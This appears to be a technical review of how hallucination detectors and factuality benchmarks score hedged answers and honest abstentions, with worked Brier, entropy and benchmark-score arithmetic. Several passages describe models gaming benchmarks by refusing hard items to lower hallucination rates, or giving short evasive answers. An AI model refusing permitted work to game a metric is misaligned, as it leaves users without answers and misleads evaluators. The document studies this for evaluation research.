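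A single answer can't show whether a model's hedges are well calibrated, because a right answer with "probably" is compatible with good or bad calibration. Testers have to group the answers by hedging phrase and compare each group's accuracy with the phrase's meaning. Each group needs many answers. With 100 answers in a group and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 5 points.

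The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures the quality of all the stated probabilities together:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability that the phrase expresses, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the 100 answers with "probably", the score is:

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

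The table shows how the score changes if the model gives the same 100 answers with other phrases:

| Phrases used | Meaning to readers | Answers a correctness judge accepts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" on all | 100% | 70 | 0.30 |
| "Probably" on all | 70% | 70 | 0.21 |
| "Possibly" on all | 30% | 70 | 0.37 |
| "Almost certainly" on 50 (45 right), "perhaps" on 50 (25 right) | 90% and 50% | 70 | 0.17 |

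The correctness judge gives the same result in every row. The Brier score penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence, and it is best in the last row, where the phrases also separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. A model that writes "probably" every time can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to check.

The squared error is 0 for a right answer with "certainly", 0.09 for a right answer with "probably", 0.49 for a wrong answer with "probably", and 1 for a wrong answer with "certainly". By Fein and colleagues' standard, an unbiased reward model ranks answers in the same order, with plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers. A scorer may therefore mark down a correct answer for hedging, provided it also scores a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. The reward models mostly failed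 to meet that condition. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the plain version only 2.4% of the time.

Both methods need a number for each phrase, but readers disagree on what it should be. If readers took "probably" to mean 85%, the Brier score in the example would rise to 0.23 and the model would count as overconfident. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests representing each phrase by a distribution of probabilities instead of a single average. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate how assertive a statement sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares its ratings with people's.

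### Do models hedge when they should?

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups real answers by phrase. A Qwen model and a Llama model answered questions from their own knowledge, with these results:

| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: right | Llama: answers | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
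| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, answers with more confident phrases were right more often, but "likely" answers were right only about half the time. Qwen also used no such phrase in two thirds of its answers, which limits how much a reader can learn from the wording. If Qwen's answers are grouped by wording, assigning each answer the exact accuracy of its group gives a Brier score of 0.221, only slightly better than the 0.236 from assigning every answer the overall accuracy of 62%.

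Testers also cannot measure a hedging phrase's accuracy (how often answers that use it are correct) on one dataset and apply it to others. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that this accuracy changes between datasets, following the model's overall accuracy.

Unprompted hedges are even less informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A detector that flagged every hedged answer would have had a precision of 64.0%, a recall of 24.7% and a false-positive rate of 11.1%. The two human raters at first agreed only moderately on how much doubt an answer expressed (κ = 0.50), and they had to reread the definitions and score the answers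 again.

These figures give a judge without a reference answer some reason to distrust a hedge. Hedges were 2.2 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so by Bayes' rule a hedge would raise a 10% chance of error to about 20%. That should change the verdict only on answers near the threshold. EMBER's judges had no such reason, because they had the reference answer and the researchers had added hedges to right and wrong answers alike.

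A hedge could also faithfully reflect a model's confidence even if that confidence is misplaced. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges reflect confidence, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They asked each question several times, measured confidence in a sentence as the share of the repeated answers that did not contradict it, and averaged these values for each hedging phrase.

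A phrase's average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For such a model, whether a sentence has a hedge is a better guide to confidence than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

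*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) similarly found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but are not calibrated in them. Training can improve their calibration. Most models in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* hedged poorly by default, but on NQ-Open, a model fine-tuned to hedge gave better confidence estimates than methods that ask for a numerical confidence.

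## Detectors that read the model's own uncertainty

Most wrong answers contain no hedge, so readers can tell little from an answer's wording about how unsure the model was. Some detectors therefore try to measure the model's uncertainty directly. They compare repeated answers to the same question, ask the model for its confidence, or examine its internal activations. These methods don't need a source text or a reference answer.

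These detectors assume that a model is usually unsure of an answer it makes up. But a model that honestly says "I don't know" is also unsure of the answer. The table shows how a detector with a perfect measure of uncertainty would treat four kinds of reply:

| What the model has learned | Reply | Uncertainty | The detector | A good detector should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Gives it | Low | Passes it | pass it |
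| No answer | Makes one up | High | Flags it | flag it |
| No answer | "I don't know" | High | Flags it | pass it |
| A wrong answer | Gives it | Low | Passes it | flag it |

A detector that flags an answer only when the model's uncertainty is high would wrongly flag an honest "I don't know" and miss a confident error. Real detectors measure uncertainty imperfectly, and some do not flag abstentions, for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

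### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers once at a low temperature, a setting that favours its most likely words. This is the answer under test.
2. It answers ten more times at a higher temperature, so that the answers vary.
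3. A language model sorts the ten answers into clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question.
4. The software adds up the probability of the answers in each cluster and calculates the entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is cluster c's share of the total probability. When a model's probabilities aren't available, a discrete version uses the cluster's share of the ten answers instead and performs about as well.

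Suppose a model answers the question about *Cry Pretty* ten times and gives four different dates, one of them four times, the others three times, twice and once. The discrete version gives:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28

The minimum is 0, when all ten answers mean the same, and the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. Other invented sets of answers give these results:

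| Ten repeated answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| The right date every time, in varying words | 0 |
| The same wrong date every time | 0 |
| "I don't know" every time | 0 |
| "I don't know" nine times and one date | 0.33 |
| Four different dates, as above | 1.28 |
| "I don't know" five times and five different dates | 1.50 |

With a threshold of 1, the detector does not flag a model that always abstains. But a model that abstains half the time and otherwise guesses scores higher than one that always guesses, and the detector flags its answer even if that answer is "I don't know".

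Semantic entropy gives a score to the question rather than to each reply, so a fabricated date and an honest abstention get the same score when the same model gives both in response to the same question. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* reports that checks of this kind cannot tell which of several answers to the same prompt are sound.

Clustering can also split up ten abstentions, because "I don't know the date" does not strictly imply "I have no record of a certification". A split of five, three and two gives an entropy of 1.03, which is high enough to trigger a flag. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar failure, in which the software separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer. Whether abstentions are flagged may therefore depend on the entailment model, and Li and colleagues use a different one in OpenHalDet from those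 used in some earlier implementations.

A hedge should not change which cluster an answer belongs to. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" as examples of answers that belong in the same cluster. A model that always gives the same answer with a hedge therefore scores 0, whether the answer is right or wrong.

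In tests with six open models on five datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, without clusters. These results provide little evidence about abstentions. GPT-4 labelled each answer by whether it meant the same as the reference, so an "I don't know" would have counted as an error, but these models rarely refused. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), which also tests semantic entropy, discards refusals because there were so few.

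GPT-4 refused more often, so Farquhar and colleagues had to add a rule for refusals. In their test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers checked 150 of the claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the software averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", the software set the entropy for that question to its maximum.

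That rule makes sense for biographies, where the claim being tested always asserts something. If GPT-4 names a birthplace in the biography but replies "unknown" when asked directly, the birthplace is suspect. But if a developer reused the rule to score abstentions, it would raise the score of a model that consistently replied "unknown" from the lowest possible to the highest. A model that consistently replied "I don't know" would still score 0, because that phrase isn't on the list.

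### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, also use repeated answers, but they score each sentence of the reply under test. The model writes its main reply and then 20 more at a higher temperature. In one version of the method, a language model decides whether each of the 20 samples supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average:

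score = (x₁ + x₂ + ... + x₂₀) / 20

Suppose the main reply is "I don't know when the RIAA certified it", and the 20 samples are 8 similar abstentions and 12 dates. The dates don't support the sentence, so its score is 12/20, or 0.6. If the main reply had been a date that three samples repeated, its score would have been 17/20, or 0.85. SelfCheckGPT can thus rank an abstention below a fabrication on the same question, which semantic entropy cannot do, but it flags both at a threshold of 0.5. If all 20 samples abstain, an abstention should score 0.

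Another version uses an entailment model and keeps only two of its three classes. With z_e and z_c for the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction:

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

Leaving out the neutral class can make a weak sign of contradiction look strong. If the raw scores are 5 for neutral, 0 for contradiction and −1 for entailment, the probability of contradiction is 0.7% with all three classes and 73% without the neutral class. A date neither confirms nor contradicts the statement that a model doesn't know the date, so such pairs will often be mostly neutral. Without the neutral class, the abstention's score then depends on how two tiny probabilities compare.

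Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia articles, of which 73% were at least partly inaccurate. A prompt for an encyclopedia article gives a model few chances to say that it doesn't know, so this test can't establish how the method treats abstentions either.

### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) prompted models for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100% on about 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,300 from SimpleQA. Models from several families gave high confidence to many wrong answers and almost no confidence to replies that did not attempt an answer. A detector that flagged low confidence would therefore flag nearly every abstention and miss many wrong answers.

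The model isn't necessarily misjudging anything here. For a reply that gives a date, the chance that it is false is one minus the chance that it is right, so low confidence is a sensible warning. A bare "I don't know" has no chance of being the right date, but it also makes no false claim about the date:

- for an answer: P(false) = 1 − P(right)
- for an abstention: P(right) = 0 and P(false) = 0

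A detector that uses the first formula to convert confidence into a hallucination score gives every abstention the worst possible score. It would need to recognise abstentions and handle them separately.

A related method, P(True), uses a probability that the model doesn't state in words. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the prompt lists the model's sampled answers, then its main answer, and asks whether the main answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "true". This version's average AUROC was 0.698. The prompt also includes up to 20 solved examples, labelled using the reference answers. An abstention among them would be labelled "false", which might lead the model to reject other abstentions.

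### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is wrong. Researchers build one as follows:

1. The model answers a set of questions while software records its activations at a chosen layer and token.
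2. A labelling program compares the answers with references and marks each one right or wrong.
3. The probe learns a weight for each number in the activation, so that wrong answers get high scores and right answers get low ones.
4. For a new answer, the probe applies these weights to the activation at the same layer and token.

The choice of token makes a large difference. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the words that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, their probes had these AUROC scores:

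| Where the probe reads the activation | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

"I don't know" contains no exact answer, so the probe has to read another token. At the last token of the question, the model hasn't started its reply, so the activation is the same whatever it goes on to write. A probe there would give a fabricated date and an honest abstention the same score if they answered the same question. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the signal at that point reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

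The last token of the reply comes after the model has abstained, so a probe there could in principle learn not to flag abstentions, depending on the training labels. Orgad and colleagues excluded refusals because they are easy to classify as incorrect, so their results don't show how their probes would score a refusal. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing* uses a probe that reads the last token at every layer, but it gives refusals and hallucinations the same label, which trains the probe to flag both.

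That probe can also control what the user sees. If it flags the first answer, the system generates a second and abstains only if the probe flags that one too. Compared with abstaining after the first flag, this reduced the abstention rate by 24.5% on average. But if the probe flags an honest "I don't know" as the first answer, the user may instead receive a fabrication that the probe missed.

Probes may also be detecting something other than falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its statement is true. An honest "I don't know" is true but involves no recall of the answer, so a probe that measures recall would probably flag it. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes earlier work in which the accuracy of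 SAPLMA, a well-known probe, fell to chance on negated sentences. Another probe, CCS, turned out to identify negation itself. "I don't know" and "The document does not give the date" are both negated sentences, which is a good reason to test probes on them.

Other errors involve little measurable uncertainty. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model could answer correctly but answered wrongly and with high certainty under a different harmless prompt. They found such errors in 9% to 43% of cases across three open models. Methods that reduced hallucinations well on average often failed on these errors.

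### False positives on words and names

Some detectors score each word, so readers can see which part of an answer is suspect. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested five of them on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 "entities", short units such as a date, a place or a single function word. About 15% were hallucinated.

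The simplest method, likelihood, flags words that the model finds improbable. Entropy flags points where many next words seemed possible. CCP checks whether the likely alternatives would change the meaning, SAR gives more weight to words that matter to the sentence, and Focus scores only key words and carries suspicion over from earlier ones. The table shows precision and recall at the threshold with the best F1. The false-positive rates follow from those two figures and the 15% prevalence, so they are approximate:

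| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% | 59% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% | 74% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% | 26% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% | 19% |

CCP got its highest F1 score when it flagged everything. Even Focus raised more false alarms than correct flags, and many of the false alarms were on names. In one biography it marked "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*, both accurate. A name can be improbable simply because many other names could have fit. Likelihood raised more false alarms on the first few words of a sentence and missed more hallucinations towards the end, where they were most common.

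These scores came from running Llama-3-8B on ChatGPT's text, so they measure how unlikely the text was according to Llama rather than ChatGPT. Sixteen other models gave broadly similar results, and larger ones were seldom much better. A model might do better scoring its own text, but this test didn't measure that.

Yeh and colleagues removed 26 biographies that ChatGPT had refused to write, so the false positives in the table are all on ordinary text. The result on an abstention may depend on how the software combines the word scores. Suppose each word is scored by its improbability, −ln p, and a model has a 40% chance of starting with "I", then continues with "don't" and "know" with 99% probability each. The scores are 0.92, 0.01 and 0.01. A fabricated date of three tokens, each with a probability of 50%, scores 0.69 three times. The abstention therefore scores higher than the date if the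 software takes the maximum, but lower if it takes the average.

| Reply | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Fabricated date | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both ways of combining the word scores are common. Averaging them ranks the abstention as safer than the fabrication, while taking the maximum of the same scores ranks it as more suspicious.

Combining many signals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tests a detector with 36 features, including consistency between answers. With the false-positive rate capped at 30%, it caught 66%, 69% and 88% of hallucinations on three datasets. A cap on the overall rate does little to prevent false positives on abstentions. If abstentions made up 20% of sound answers, a detector could flag all of them, plus an eighth of the correct answers, and still meet the 30% cap.

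### Kim and colleagues' case that detectors find doubt, not hallucination

Kim and colleagues argue that uncertainty-based detectors respond more strongly to expressed doubt than to hallucination. They define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, which excludes both "I don't know" and wrong answers given with stated doubt. SimpleQA's rules don't exclude the latter.

Their audit covers 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% count any factual error, 21% use the term for output that is unfaithful to a source, and 4% use it for inconsistency within a response. Only 23% of the papers use one of the first two definitions and distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and some of those acknowledge the distinction without applying it.

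The researchers also ran a small survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so.

The paper overstates its audit's findings when it says that 77% of methods treat uncertainty as part of hallucination detection or as a proxy for it. Only 11 of the 91 papers it lists use uncertainty as a proxy. Most of the others treat all wrong outputs alike, which doesn't require measuring uncertainty.

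To separate types of error, Kim and colleagues use a re-elicitation test. They reword the question, change the instructions or adjust the sampling settings, without adding hints, and see whether the model ever gets the answer right. A question that the model answers correctly in its original form gets no error label. The others get one of three:

| Label | Correct under any condition? | Doubt under any condition? | A hallucination? |
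|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Yes | Either | Yes |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | Yes | No |
| Confabulation | No | No | Yes |

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. By Kim and colleagues' test, that error would be a semantic illusion.

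The full set of conditions combines 30 paraphrases, three instructions that ask only for an answer, and five sampling settings, or 450 in all. A second labelling scheme adds an instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, which brings the total to 600. The invitation changed the labels considerably:

| Labelling scheme | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
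|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to abstain | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The team then evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Seven of the methods use uncertainty, among them SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy. These are their average results, with standard deviations across methods:

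| Label | Mean score, answer-only | Mean score, with invitation | Missed, answer-only | Missed, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.54 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.29 | 34.2% ± 25.6 | 50.4% ± 33.5 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 ± 0.20 | 0.42 ± 0.21 | 35.6% ± 24.7 | 35.9% ± 24.9 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 ± 0.25 | 0.57 ± 0.19 | 22.9% ± 21.4 | 30.8% ± 23.0 |

Replies that expressed uncertainty had the highest average score under both schemes. Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure, since by their definition these replies are not hallucinations. The labels seem to capture a real difference between errors, because methods that try to correct answers fixed about 30% of semantic illusions but only 2% to 4% of confabulations.

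### Which replies did the detectors score?

High scores for "expressed uncertainty" are a failure only if the replies that the detectors scored expressed doubt, and most of them probably didn't. The detectors received only the original question, and the invitation to abstain was used only to assign labels. A question gets the label if the model expresses doubt under at least one condition and never answers correctly under any. With all 30 paraphrases, 150 conditions include the invitation. If the model had an independent 2% chance of abstaining under each, it would abstain at least once for 95% of questions.

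The answer-only scheme counts a question as a confabulation only if the reply to the original question is wrong and expresses no doubt. The share of questions labelled "expressed uncertainty" rose from 2% to 32% when the invitation was added to the conditions, so at least 30 of those 32 percentage points came from former confabulations. If the original replies were the same under both schemes, more than nine in ten of the "expressed uncertainty" questions originally received a confident wrong answer, and a detector was right to flag those answers.

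The results fit this reading. If only the labels changed, the overall miss rate should be the same under both schemes, and it is:

- answer-only: 0.36 × 34.2% + 0.62 × 35.6% + 0.02 × 22.9% = 34.8%
- with invitation: 0.04 × 50.4% + 0.64 × 35.9% + 0.32 × 30.8% = 34.8%

The label shares are for ten paraphrases and the miss rates may be for a different number, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, the new labels removed the questions on which the model would express doubt if given the option, so the rise in missed confabulations from 34.2% to 50.4% doesn't mean the detectors got worse when the model was free to abstain. The remaining 4% are errors the model repeats even with that option, so it is unsurprising that measures of uncertainty miss about half of them.

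The paper's appendices don't show which replies were abstentions. One gives a single prompt for all responses in the study, asking for a best guess and a confidence score, while another lists the four instructions used for labelling. Neither reports how often the reply that a detector scored was an "I don't know". Some of these replies may fall within the 2% of questions with expressed uncertainty under the answer-only scheme. The detectors flagged 77.1% of that group on average, but a question could also enter the group because of one doubtful reply among hundreds.

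Honest abstentions could also be labeled semantic illusions, because that label requires only that the original reply wasn't correct and that some other condition produced the right answer. If a model replied "I don't know" to the original question but guessed correctly once in 450 attempts, the abstention would count as a hallucination, and a detector that didn't flag it would be scored as having missed one.

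The study therefore doesn't measure the abstention false-positive rate. Its best evidence on real abstentions is that models attach near-zero confidence to them, but this applies to detectors based on stated confidence. To measure the rate for the other methods, the researchers would have to select the questions where the original reply abstained and report how many each method flagged.

An average over seven methods is a poor guide to any one of them. Under the answer-only scheme, expressed uncertainty scored only 0.07 higher than confabulation, while the standard deviations across methods were 0.21 and 0.25. The same methods scored both kinds of response, so the gap could still be consistent across methods, but the paper doesn't report it for each one. Methods that rely on doubt in the model's output were best at flagging expressed uncertainty and worst at flagging confabulations. Methods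 that use internal states flagged confabulations more often than semantic illusions. Each of these groups contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group.

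## Benchmarks for grounding and factuality, and how they score abstention

Some hallucination benchmarks test detectors, and others test models. A detector benchmark uses a fixed set of labelled answers and scores a detector on how well its flags match the labels. Its makers can label an "I don't know" as sound, label it as hallucinated, or discard it. In a model benchmark, each model writes new answers, and a detector or an LLM judge grades them to produce the model's score. The scoring rule determines how an "I don't know" affects that score.

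### Benchmarks that test detectors

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses from six language models. The models answered questions and summarised news from supplied texts, and described businesses from structured data. Annotators marked the words that the source contradicted or did not support, so testers can score a detector on whole responses or on single words.

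The released data also include a quality rating for each answer. One rating, "incorrect refusal", marks cases where the model declined to answer although the source had relevant information. Testers can use it to exclude needless refusals or to count how many a detector flags. Justified abstentions have no rating of their own, so testers have to find them by reading the answers.

*HaluEval* (2023) has 35,000 examples. Of these, 30,000 pair a correct answer from an existing dataset with a hallucinated one that ChatGPT was instructed to write. The other 5,000 are ChatGPT's replies to ordinary requests, and human annotators found hallucinations in about 19.5% of them. The constructed pairs leave almost no room for abstention, because one answer is correct and the other is deliberately fabricated. A detector could therefore score very well on them and still flag every "I don't know" in real use.

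LLM-AggreFact, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024), combines 11 older datasets. Each item is a claim, a source document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The main measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

At its release, a checker with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4. Balanced accuracy gives hallucinated and sound claims equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of sound claim. A bare "I don't know" makes no claim, so it doesn't naturally belong in the set.

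*FaithBench* (2024) collects summaries by ten models, with labels from human experts. It uses summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time. The selection explains much of this low accuracy. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy across such cases is 50%, however good they are elsewhere. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) later got substantially better results from an LLM judge by showing it human-labelled hallucinations from other summaries of the same article. A detector in everyday use has no such examples for the text it is checking.

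OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, excludes abstentions from scoring.

### Grading models on groundedness

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding (2024) gives models 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three LLM judges grade the responses in two steps. They first disqualify any response that doesn't adequately address the request, which counts as a failure, then check whether the document supports the remaining responses. The first step keeps models from scoring well with short, evasive answers that contain nothing to contradict. An "I don't know" also fails this step, so it lowers the model's score as much as a fabrication does, even though it invents nothing. At launch, the best model scored 83.6%.

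Vectara treats refusals the opposite way. Its leaderboard asks models to summarise 7,731 articles using only the text supplied, and gives them a fixed sentence to return if they can't: "I am unable to summarize this text." The company's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. Here a high score is good, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals are left out of the hallucination rate, and a separate answer rate shows how many articles the model summarised:

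hallucination rate = summaries scored below 0.5 / all summaries

answer rate = summaries / articles

When Vectara launched this version, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%.

Vectara acknowledges that excluding refusals lets a model lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult articles. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10% of the articles. Refusing articles at random leaves the rate at 10%. If the model refuses 30% of the articles, and those are twice as likely as average to cause a hallucination, the rate falls to 5.7%, although the remaining summaries are no better than before. The articles have content to summarise, so most such refusals would be needless.

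Vectara limited its chart of the top 25 models to those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which allows up to 386 refusals. If a model has a 10% hallucination rate and the articles it refuses are twice as likely as average to produce a hallucination, refusing them lowers its rate only to 9.5%. A model that somehow refused exactly the articles it was about to get wrong could still reach 5.3%. The cutoff therefore removes most of the advantage a model could gain by refusing, but it also excludes cautious models from the chart.

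### Grading models on factuality

SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up question set by Haas and colleagues, has 1,000 short questions. Like the original SimpleQA, it grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its headline score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, this simplifies to:

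F = 2C / (N + A)

On the original SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains far more often, answered 22%. The more cautious model still has the higher F score, 29.7% against 24.1%. But guessing can raise F even at fairly low confidence. With C correct answers and A attempts on N questions, one more attempt raises the expected F whenever its chance of being right exceeds C / (N + A), which is half the current F. That threshold is about 15% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. It is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score, 55.6%, at the launch of SimpleQA Verified.

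HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, includes a set of short questions drawn from Wikipedia. It reports how often a model refuses and calculates the hallucination rate from the remaining answers. Vectara uses the same rule, and in both cases a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing questions it would otherwise get wrong. KGHaluBench counts abstentions as a separate outcome and reports each outcome as a share of all questions.

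Published hallucination rates thus have different denominators. On the SimpleQA results of the two OpenAI models, the choice makes a large difference:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Attempted questions | 76% | 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The middle row shows how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. The bottom row, which AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate, shows what the model does when it can't produce the right answer.

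### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a factual benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without tools. They are told that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

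A grading model puts each answer into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" is not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the numbers in these four classes, the two main measures are:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

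hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partial answers add nothing to it and subtract nothing. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers altogether, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70%. It does not hallucinate on 70% of questions:

- not answered correctly: 100% − 68.4% = 31.6%
- wrong: 70% of 31.6% = 22.1% of all questions
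- index: 68.4 − 22.1 = 46.3

The launch results show how far the measures can diverge. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published figures, as do the last three index values and the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.1:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
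| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. They consider this case rare in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

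Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also replaced the grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores from version 1.1 are not comparable with those from the earlier version.

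Artificial Analysis now calls the index the Net Score on its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the highest Net Score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, give or take a few points for rounding. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

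LFM3-1.7B is a very small model, which may help explain its third place. According to OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, a small model can find it easier to recognize questions it can't answer. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate its confidence. But a low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's answers trustworthy. A model with an accuracy of 5% and a hallucination rate of 8% would be wrong on 7.6% of all questions, or about 60% of those it answered.

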